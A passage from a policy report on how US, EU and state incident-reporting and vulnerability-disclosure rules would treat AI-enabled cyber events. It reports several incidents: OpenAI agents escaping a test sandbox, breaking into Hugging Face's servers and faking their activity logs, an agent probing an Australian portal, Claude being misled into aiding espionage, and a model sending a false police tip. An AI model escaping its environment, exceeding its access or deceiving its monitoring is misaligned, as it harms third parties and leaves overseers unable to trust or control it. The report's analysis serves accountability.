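Congress told CISA to consider the "sophistication or novelty of the tactics" when deciding which incidents to cover. CISA considered this factor and proposed not to use it. It wanted reports of successful attacks whether the tactics were crude or new, and it noted that a victim may not know at first how sophisticated an attack was. The use of an AI model would therefore neither raise nor lower the threshold. Even the first intrusion by a new kind of autonomous agent would not have to be reported if its effects were small.

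### Near misses and authorised tests

US law generally defines a cyber incident to include an event that "actually or imminently" jeopardises a system. For CIRCIA, Congress narrowed that definition to exclude an occurrence that "imminently, but not actually, jeopardizes" information or the systems that hold it. If a model finds a way into a power company's control system but does not use it, or if an attempted break-in fails, no cyber incident has occurred under CIRCIA.

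The Department of Homeland Security has a broader model definition, meant to make federal reporting rules consistent. It includes potential disruption of operations and incidents still under investigation that "could reasonably lead to" a listed effect. CISA left both out because the statute requires the effect to have occurred. CISA can set the final threshold above the statutory minimum but not below it, so the final rule cannot extend the reporting duty to near misses or capability findings.

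CIRCIA also excludes incidents that someone causes "in good faith" while doing what the system's owner or operator specifically asked for. The usual case is a penetration test, in which experts paid by a company to attack its systems accidentally knock one offline. CISA would also exempt damage by independent security researchers if the owner had authorised their work beforehand, for example through a bug bounty programme that pays people for reporting flaws. A researcher who breaks in without permission would not be exempt, even if they meant well and explained how they did it, but the entity would have to report the break-in only if it had a substantial effect.

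The request can come from someone other than the victim. If a cloud provider authorises a test on its own systems and the test cuts off customers, neither the provider nor those customers need to report it. This matters for labs, which run attacks by their own models on their own computers.

The two remaining exclusions matter less for AI. CISA would exempt lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant. The statute exempts threats of disruption made to extort money, unless the attacker carries them out. A covered entity that pays a ransom must still report the payment.

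### The clocks and the contents of a report

A covered entity must report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours after it "reasonably believes" that one has occurred. The statute forbids CISA to set an earlier deadline. The entity must report a ransom payment within 24 hours after paying. The 72 hours can start before the entity knows who attacked it or how, so it can't wait for an investigation to end. It reports what it knows and must then promptly supply any substantial new information until it tells CISA that the incident is over.

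This starting point suits a victim, which usually learns of an attack from its effects. But some victims learn of an intrusion only when a lab tells them. If the lab spends a month preparing a full account before telling the victim, the victim's report is delayed by a month, and CIRCIA penalises neither of them.

The proposed report covers the affected systems, the dates, the vulnerabilities exploited, the attacker's techniques, any malicious software and whoever the victim thinks was responsible. The list does not include whether the attacker used AI. A victim that knew could say so when describing the techniques, but it would have no particular reason to investigate.

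CISA could fix this simply by adding a question about AI to its online form, because the proposed rule requires entities to supply any other information the form asks for. CISA has already been revising its current incident form while the rule is pending. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in November that the agency had added detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. That helps analysts compare intrusions, but ATT&CK mainly classifies what an attacker did, such as stealing credentials, which either a person or a model can do.

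### Protection for those who report

CIRCIA's protections are much stronger than the EU Code's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Federal, state and local authorities may not use information obtained solely through a report to take regulatory action against the covered entity, unless they accept CIRCIA reports to satisfy their own reporting rules. Nobody can sue over the act of reporting. Courts cannot admit the report as evidence, and the public cannot obtain it through freedom of information laws. Litigants can still obtain emails and logs that the entity created for other purposes.

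An entity that fails to report loses much of this protection. CISA can ask for information and, if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, issue a subpoena that the courts can enforce. It may give regulators or prosecutors what it learns through the subpoena. State and local governments are exempt from these powers, so reporting is close to voluntary for them.

Anyone can also report a cyber incident voluntarily, and the statute extends the same protections to such reports. A lab could use this route to tell CISA that its model had broken into someone else's system, but the protections are poorly suited to that situation. The ban on regulatory use protects "the covered entity", which is most naturally the victim. The government may also use any report to investigate or prosecute a crime arising from the incident, which a victim would welcome but a lab might fear because it could be the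 suspect. Voluntary reporting covers "cyber incidents", and Congress removed events that are only imminent from that term, so it is doubtful that a lab reporting a near miss or a capability finding would be protected at all.

### When a lab would have to report

A frontier lab would probably be a covered entity. A company that sells AI software fits most naturally in the information technology sector, and the leading labs are far too large to be small businesses. A smaller lab could still be covered if it knowingly supplies software or services to the federal government, or if it sells software with direct or privileged access to computing resources, which many coding agents arguably have.

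But a covered lab would have to report only incidents that affect the lab itself. If thieves copied a model's weights or an attack took the lab's service offline for a day, the lab would have to tell CISA. If the lab's model caused a similar outage at a hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but the lab would not.

CISA makes the same point about service providers. When attackers reach a customer by compromising its cloud provider, the provider must report only if it is a covered entity and itself suffers a substantial incident. Damage to customers could cause such an incident if it was bad enough to disrupt the provider's own business. A lab whose model carried out an attack is less likely to have to report than that provider, since the lab's own systems may never have been compromised.

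CISA had sensible reasons for this design. A hospital knows that its records system is down, and it can describe the damage and preserve the evidence. When Congress wrote the law, the attacker was normally a criminal or a foreign government, and neither would report its own attack. The law did not provide for an attacker that has a complete log of the attack and a legal department that could report it.

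### The complaint about over-reporting

CISA believed the statutory minimum was high enough to keep out minor incidents, but many of the organisations that would have to report disagree. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), written for the law firm Covington & Burling, summarises the town halls CISA held on the proposal in June 2026. Several speakers warned that the definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of little value. Many wanted CISA to drop the size test for covered entities and keep only the sector criteria.

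CISA did not commit to either change. It repeatedly asked speakers for specific wording and objective criteria, which suggests it was open to clarifying the rule if someone could show it how. That was a fair request, because "substantial" is hard to replace with a number. Twenty stolen passwords may matter more than a million stolen email addresses. The proposal also encourages entities to report an incident or ask CISA when they are unsure whether it qualifies, and a cautious company will often report.

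Duplicate reporting is a related complaint. CISA counted more than three dozen federal reporting requirements already in effect, and Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes utilities that may owe several agencies separate reports on one incident, each with its own deadline and definition. CIRCIA lets an entity skip the report to CISA if it sends substantially similar information to another agency on a similar timetable and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. But Fein and colleagues point out that the proposal identified no existing requirement that would qualify. In September National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

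### Where the rule stands

The statute required CISA to issue a final rule within 18 months of the proposal, by October 2025. The agency missed that deadline, and a shutdown of its parent department contributed to the delay. It then aimed for September 2026. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the agency was still finishing the rule that month while preparing to fill hundreds of vacancies.

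CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The law firm Wiley, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, called the review a last chance for outside groups to press for changes. The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, according to Mascellino. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, in this case until 30 December. Fein and colleagues expect the requirements to stay broadly as proposed, though CISA may narrow who must report and what a report must contain.

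### The five events under the proposed rule

If the proposed rule had been in force, the espionage campaign run with Claude would have produced a few reports, all from victims. The targets included financial institutions and chemical manufacturers, many of which would be covered entities if they were in the United States. Those that lost sensitive data or administrator-level credentials would have had to report within 72 hours of realising it, and some might have first realised it when Anthropic warned them. Targets that kept the intruders out would not have had to report. CISA might have received several apparently unrelated reports, none of which had to mention Claude, and Anthropic would have had no duty to connect them.

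The Hugging Face intrusion fits the definition well, because the agents' theft of credentials and private code looks like a substantial loss of confidentiality. Hugging Face would probably be a covered information technology company, depending on its size and customers. Its report would have been due at about the time it published its notice on 16 July, and telling law enforcement would not have replaced that report. Once the companies matched their evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face would have had to send an update naming OpenAI, so CISA would have learned from the victim whose agents were responsible.

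OpenAI was also a victim of its own agents, which took over its package server. It found signs of the takeover on 5 July. If the takeover was a covered cyber incident, the report was due on 8 July, three days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. But OpenAI would have had a good argument against reporting, because it had authorised the test, and CISA's example of an excluded incident is an authorised test that accidentally causes real damage. The argument is weaker for the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents broke into servers whose owner had not requested a test.

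The proposal covers only organisations with a legal presence in the United States, and the Medicare portal belongs to an Australian government agency. If the same event had happened to an American state government, the state would be a covered entity, but an agent that read some program files and left a small test file would probably not have caused a substantial loss of confidentiality. The fourth effect would not apply either, unless the agent had come in through a compromised supplier. Neither the state nor the lab would probably have to report the event.

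Philadelphia's police force is large enough to be a covered entity, but a false tip sent through a public web form and filtered out as spam did not disrupt the police or expose their data. CISA lists false emergency calls among the possible results of a substantial incident, but its example is an attack on a communications company that causes such calls to go out. Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos could discover serious software flaws is further from the threshold, because CIRCIA excludes even an attack that is about to succeed. If an intruder later used one of those flaws to do substantial damage to a covered entity, the victim's report would have to describe the flaw but would not have to name the model that found it.

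## CVE practice: a flaw counts before anyone is attacked

Security specialists have kept a public list of software flaws, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), since 1999, whether or not anyone has been harmed by them. Each flaw gets its own number, so that a vendor, a customer and a government agency can tell whether they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the list with sponsorship from CISA and its parent department, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

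Taking part in CVE is voluntary. Its governing board can strip an organisation that breaks the rules of its authority to assign CVE numbers, but the board cannot fine anyone or force a company to reveal a flaw.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Hundreds of organisations assign CVE numbers. Many are software suppliers covering their own products; others are research groups, national response teams and firms that run bug bounties. The organisation whose remit best fits a flaw, usually the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign it a number.

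The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that "can be exploited" to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. A numbering authority should assign a CVE number if it has reasonable evidence that the flaw exists, if the flaw is public or soon will be, and if the product falls within its remit. A flaw can qualify even if nobody has used it in an attack and the supplier has no fix.

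The rules also favour recording doubtful cases. An organisation that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign a number anyway, so that people can at least discuss the problem. CIRCIA and the EU AI Act have no such rule for doubtful incidents, although CISA encourages companies to report when unsure.

However, an organisation must not assign a CVE number to a flaw that will stay secret. The rules recommend disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when people outside the supplier need to act. But a company that finds a flaw in its own product can still fix it without disclosing it, so the CVE total includes only flaws that somebody chose to publish.

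### One flaw from discovery to publication

Suppose a model finds a flaw in a free software library that thousands of applications use to open pictures. A malformed picture makes the library run an attacker's code. The person directing the model checks that the flaw is real, then privately sends the library's maintainers instructions for reproducing it.

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw and the software's maintainers agree to keep the flaw secret while the maintainers write a fix. This period, called the embargo, often lasts about 90 days. The practice is mostly customary. The CVE Program does not impose a disclosure policy, though an organisation considering whether to assign a CVE number to a flaw in someone else's product should make a reasonable effort to notify the supplier.

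During the embargo, the maintainers reserve a CVE number if they have the authority, or the finder asks another organisation for one. If the maintainers deny that the flaw exists, the finder can dispute their decision. Under the August rules, a supplier now loses its right to the first decision if it accepts requests for numbers only on terms that prevent publication.

On the agreed day, the maintainers release the fix and a public notice. Whoever assigned the CVE number should publish the CVE record within 24 hours of making the number public, and must do so within 72. The record names the affected product, describes the type of flaw and links to a public source. Because the time is counted from when the number becomes public, a flaw can stay under embargo for months without anyone missing a deadline.

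Publication carries risk because a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers found hackers getting better at using AI to study patches and exploit critical flaws. Users who haven't installed the fix may be in more danger just after publication than just before.

### When attackers use the flaw

The picture flaw crosses a second threshold if someone starts using it to break into computers. CISA has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities since 2021. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that CISA created the catalogue alongside a directive ordering federal agencies to patch the listed flaws by set deadlines. The flaw keeps its CVE number in the catalogue, so defenders can connect the warning to what they already know about it.

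In June, CISA (2026) directed agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to defer the rest. Exploitation is now one of four criteria, according to ExecutiveGov. The others are whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. An agency can therefore treat a flaw as urgent before anyone exploits it. The automation criterion looks especially relevant to AI agents, but it is a test of the flaw, so it applies whether or not anyone has used an AI model.

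Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. They must also report severe incidents affecting the security of their products, with the final report due within a month. A single online platform delivers each report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

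| | CVE list | CISA's catalogue | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A flaw exists and is, or soon will be, public | Attackers have exploited the flaw | The manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting the flaw |
| Main duty | Organisations in the programme publish a record | Federal agencies patch | Manufacturers report |
| Audience | Everyone | Everyone | A national response team and ENISA |

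According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the European duty depends on what the manufacturer knows. A manufacturer need not search its old products for exploited flaws, but a customer's complaint or a newspaper article can start the reporting period. The firm considers the practical priority to be deciding what counts as "becoming aware" and who in the company makes that judgment.

Reports often arrive before a patch exists, which would make the reporting platform a valuable target for spies. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a supplementary EU law that allows authorities to delay passing reports on. A flaw can therefore stay under embargo even after exploitation begins, but the manufacturer must then report it to the authorities.

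The Act's definition of active exploitation was clearly written with human attackers in mind. It requires "reliable evidence" (quoted in ComplexDiscovery, 2026) that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. An agent that breaks into a server while looking for test answers lacks permission, but it is much less clear that the agent is a malicious actor. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the duty to report never arose, even though the server's owner would suffer the same damage as in a human attack.

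### What a CVE record leaves out

A CVE record describes a flaw in a product, but it need not include how anyone found the flaw, how long the search took, or whether a model could find similar flaws in other software. The rules forbid crediting people or tools in the description, though they can be credited in a separate field. A regulator might therefore be unable to tell from CVE records alone which models are dangerous.

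It is hard to count the flaws that one lab has discovered. For VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity combined CVE records, other advisories, Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's own ledger, and checked some advisories by hand. He found 442 CVE numbers attributable to Anthropic. This count measures published flaws, so it depends on how extensively Anthropic searched and how many flaws maintainers confirmed, as well as on what its models can do.

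Flaws in models themselves are hard to handle for a different reason. The rules do not exclude AI, and they forbid refusing a CVE number solely because of the type of technology. If a coding assistant runs a command without asking for the user's approval when it should have, the flaw is in ordinary software and the supplier can fix it. But a model may also follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page because of how it learned to read text. No single line of code causes that behaviour, and retraining may reduce it without removing it.

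The CVE Program counts flaws separately if each can be fixed independently. When one product's behaviour makes others vulnerable, each insecure product gets its own CVE number if it could have used the first product securely. If no secure way exists, one number covers them all. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether there is a secure way to use a model that sometimes obeys hidden instructions, so the result might be one record or several hundred.

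Bypassing a model's safeguards will often not qualify for the CVE list. Under the CVE rules, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" defence should not normally count unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw. A filter that tries to recognise malicious requests is imperfect almost by definition. The rules also advise against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, which would exclude flaws in a lab's internal research prototype.

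### The list under strain from AI

The CVE list's low threshold was manageable while finding flaws took scarce human skill. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. A rival tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. In September, the full-year forecast was still 96,000, according to *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026).

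Suppliers are publishing fixes at a similar pace. Microsoft's October update fixed more than 1,400 flaws. Krebs on Security reported that this was more than the company had fixed in any earlier full year. Microsoft credited language models for the volume.

Attackers use only about 1.4 per cent of these flaws, according to VulnCheck, which says the share has stayed stable. Because the total has doubled, a stable share means about twice as many exploited flaws. Newly published flaws have also had little time to attract attackers. Greig reports that Google's researchers, using a different method, counted 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The gap between 141 and the roughly 1,400 implied by VulnCheck's share suggests that whether a flaw meets an exploitation threshold also depends heavily on who is watching and what they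 count.

NIST has stopped trying to examine every CVE record. Its National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to these records. NIST completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. In April NIST (2026) announced that it would add details first to flaws that meet new priority criteria and mark the others "lowest priority". It moved unfinished records published before March into a category with no scheduled date, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has supplied one.

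This sorting keeps the threshold for listing a flaw low but raises the threshold for analysing it. NIST accepts that its criteria may miss some flaws with a potentially high impact. Users can request analysis of a flaw by email, but they first have to suspect that it matters. Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST also asked in August for public advice on rebuilding the database for AI-driven research.

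CISA has made a similar change. In September, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was dropping its weekly bulletins. Days later, CISA published a plan to improve CVE records. Experts interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) generally liked the plan's aims but doubted its details. One of them, Tom Alrich, pointed out that a growing share of records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software. Without that name, a company's tools can't easily check whether the company uses that software.

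### Anthropic's ledger and the shortage of maintainers

Publishing a record takes much less work than confirming and fixing a flaw. Through Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April, Anthropic gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of what it finds. VulnCheck compared two versions of that ledger.

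| Entries in Anthropic's ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 findings had gone to maintainers without being marked fixed. Garrity regards the record as a failure, noting that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and a tool that finds flaws quickly doesn't give them more time to fix them.

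The figure of 217 probably understates the fixes, though. Garrity's own tally of 442 CVE numbers is about twice as large, which suggests that the ledger is not up to date. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only the open-source work, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and patch in their own products. The ledger is better evidence of a backlog than of how much the project has helped.

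The backlog of unreviewed flaws begins at Anthropic. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws in October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic now offers free scans to projects that ask for them, which VulnCheck argues shifts the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still waiting. One project's results can't establish the error rate across all projects, but they show how much work even a short list can create.

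The duplicates are more worrying. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Some duplicates may be late corrections to the ledger. But if other researchers are finding the same flaws, attackers with comparable models could find them too. In that case, an embargo that lasts because nobody has time to write the fix gives less protection every month.

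### What would carry over to AI events

CVE practice allows a flaw to be recorded before anyone is attacked through it. A similar register could record an agent's escape from a test or its entry into another company's server, even if the agent did no damage. The lab would first tell whoever could limit the danger, then file a short record, and publish the details once it was safe. If the recorded event later harmed someone, the lab would have to file a fuller report more quickly, much as exploitation of a flaw now triggers a duty to report under the Cyber Resilience Act.

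A shared number would also help people who know only part of what happened. Hugging Face and OpenAI would still have had to connect their evidence themselves, but every other affected company could then have filed what it knew under the same number.

CVE practice fits a capability finding less well because a capability can't be patched. If Anthropic discovers that Mythos can break into browsers, browser makers can fix the particular flaws it found, but Mythos can still find more. Anthropic can restrict access or add safeguards, but neither removes the ability, and another lab's model may have it a few months later. An embargo on the finding therefore has no natural end date, such as the day a fix is ready.

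Capabilities also can't be counted the way flaws can. Two analysts can usually agree on whether two flaws need separate fixes, but whether a model can break into a bank depends on the time, money and tools it gets. A register of capabilities would therefore need an agreed test and a score at which reporting begins.

A lab that tests its own unreleased model would also lack the usual pressure to disclose. When an outsider finds a flaw, they may publish it if the supplier ignores their report. Here the lab is both finder and supplier, and may be the only party that knows what it found.

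### The five events under CVE practice

Claude Mythos produces the most CVE records of the five. Each confirmed flaw in a public product can get a CVE number once someone is ready to disclose it, but the finding about the model's capability does not get one.

The custom worked quickly in the Hugging Face intrusion, when OpenAI reported the flaw in its package server to JFrog a day after opening an incident. JFrog supplies the server software to others, so the flaw was a natural candidate for a CVE number. But a vulnerability report needs to explain only the flaw, and OpenAI's report to JFrog did not warn anyone that agents had escaped a test. The European duty had not yet begun, but if it had applied, JFrog would have had to decide whether OpenAI's own agents were malicious actors.

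Any previously unknown product flaws used in the espionage campaign run with Claude would qualify for the CVE list, and evidence of their use would qualify them for CISA's catalogue. The human spies would clearly count as malicious actors under the Cyber Resilience Act, but its reporting duty applies only to the makers of the exploited products and began a year after the campaign. Misleading Claude into helping would probably count as bypassing an imperfect safeguard.

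The flaw in the Medicare statistics portal would merit a CVE number if it lay in commercial software that other agencies also use. A mistake in the portal's own settings would not, because only Services Australia would need to act. A CVE record would not need to mention that an AI agent had already used the flaw.

Under CVE practice, the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police would produce no record, because the form worked as its designers intended.

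## California and New York: rules written for frontier developers

California requires the companies that build frontier models to report certain incidents involving those models, whoever the victim is. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first law of its kind in the country. On 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a state official told a legislative hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, identifies the official as Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

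The high threshold came out of a political compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, then introduced SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis called "much narrower than its predecessor". Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

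New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses most of the text of California's law but sets a much shorter deadline. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer is "large" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides these incidents into four kinds.

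| What happens | What else the statute requires |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | The deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it |

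If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a lab's best model, the lab does not have to tell California unless the theft leads to someone's death or injury, and by then it may have no way of knowing that the stolen copy was involved. The EU's Code of Practice lists theft of weights as an example of a breach to report within five days. But the lab may have to report to California if a model tricks the lab's own monitoring system, even if nobody has been hurt and nothing has left the lab.

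There is a case for treating deception this strictly, because a lab that can't trust its monitoring can't be sure it would notice the other three kinds of incident. Waiting for an injury before requiring a report of stolen weights is harder to justify, because the lab can't take the copy back and the thieves can remove the model's safeguards.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain a second, broader definition of a critical safety incident, under which stolen weights also count if the theft causes damage to or loss of property. But that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, and does not require the lab to report anything.

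### What makes a risk catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of that harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
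- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

For an AI-enabled cyber event, the condition about human oversight matters as much as the amount of damage. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a bank is supervising it, so the attack would not qualify under the second item, however large the loss. If an agent chose the bank and broke in by itself, the conduct would qualify, but the loss would still have to exceed $1 billion. Destroyed data counts toward that loss because property can be intangible, but a fall in the victim's share price does not.

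The statute also excludes risks from information publicly available in similar form elsewhere, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

These definitions leave out some serious attacks. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital and a patient died, one death would be far too few to count as a catastrophic risk. The loss-of-control category requires only one death or injury, but it probably wouldn't apply either, because the model would have been doing what its users wanted.

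A critical safety incident includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", a phrase that is open to argument. It most naturally means that the 50 casualties or the $1 billion loss have occurred. A looser reading would include smaller harm from an event that could foreseeably have been that bad, but the state's response to the Hugging Face intrusion suggests that it does not read the law so loosely.

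### The exclusion for evaluations

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents escaped. The statutory exclusion is narrower, covering only deception of the developer in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Labs routinely test whether a model will lie to them, and without the exclusion, a test that elicited a lie could become a reportable incident.

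OpenAI designed its ExploitGym test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the evaluation exclusion alone does not settle the question. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like a deceptive technique against monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to get test answers and that nothing they did made a catastrophe materially more likely.

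METR's findings came out in late August, after Snow had testified. The Office of Emergency Services has since told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true of the statute as a whole, but it does not explain why faked logs fall outside the deception category.

### Deadlines, penalties and protection

A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. The statute does not define discovery, so, as in the EU, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. The report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later.

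If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But this deadline applies only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If a developer loses control of a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone, the risk that it soon will doesn't trigger the 24-hour duty unless the model has also deceived the developer. The Act also has no general duty to warn the victim.

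Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the Act, and only from large developers. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the Act.

California exempts the reports from public records requests, but the Act contains no safe harbour like CIRCIA's ban on using a report as evidence. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

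A lab can break SB 53 without having a reportable incident. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and they must not make materially misleading statements about their compliance. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards its framework required (Fortune, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta has since opened an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that the investigation now includes a subpoena to OpenAI.

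### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53's best source of information about dangerous capabilities is its requirement for risk summaries, which are separate from incident reports. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the office. Such an assessment might cover whether a model could carry out a major cyberattack unsupervised or get around the developer's oversight.

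The state could therefore learn of a finding about a model's capabilities before the developer releases the model, which is earlier than the EU's AI Office would receive a full Model Report.

However, the Act requires only a summary of the assessments the lab has made, not test results or examples. The summary need not include findings that fall short of catastrophic risk, and a quarterly schedule could delay the report of an urgent finding by almost three months. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, so the summary may not reach anyone who could fix the software the model learned to attack.

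When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The report gives the public some information about the model's capabilities, though the developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

### What California has received, and what it may change

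No critical safety incident report under SB 53 is publicly known. The state has a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but does not appear to have published a count of either. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If it has reviewed only one or two, it will struggle to describe them without revealing which lab was involved.

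An absence of reports would be hard to interpret, because the threshold is so high that a lab that complies fully and a lab that ignores the reporting duty could both have filed nothing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but now wants it strengthened, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. SB 53 already applies to models that a lab uses only internally, so covering near misses would be the larger change in California.

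In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, proposes expanded incident reporting and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, and the definitions in SB 53 remain as enacted. California bills usually take effect the following January, and earlier effect generally requires a two-thirds vote or some other special route (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Bauer-Kahan introduced a new AI safety bill, AB 1, on 7 December 2026.

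### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending law, Senate Bill 8828, replaced the text with one much closer to California's.

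The two states now define a critical safety incident in very similar terms. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the same thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the same condition that stolen weights count only if death or bodily injury follows. New York's law differs mostly in how quickly developers must report and what the state can do if they don't.

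| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration | None | Large developers must register |
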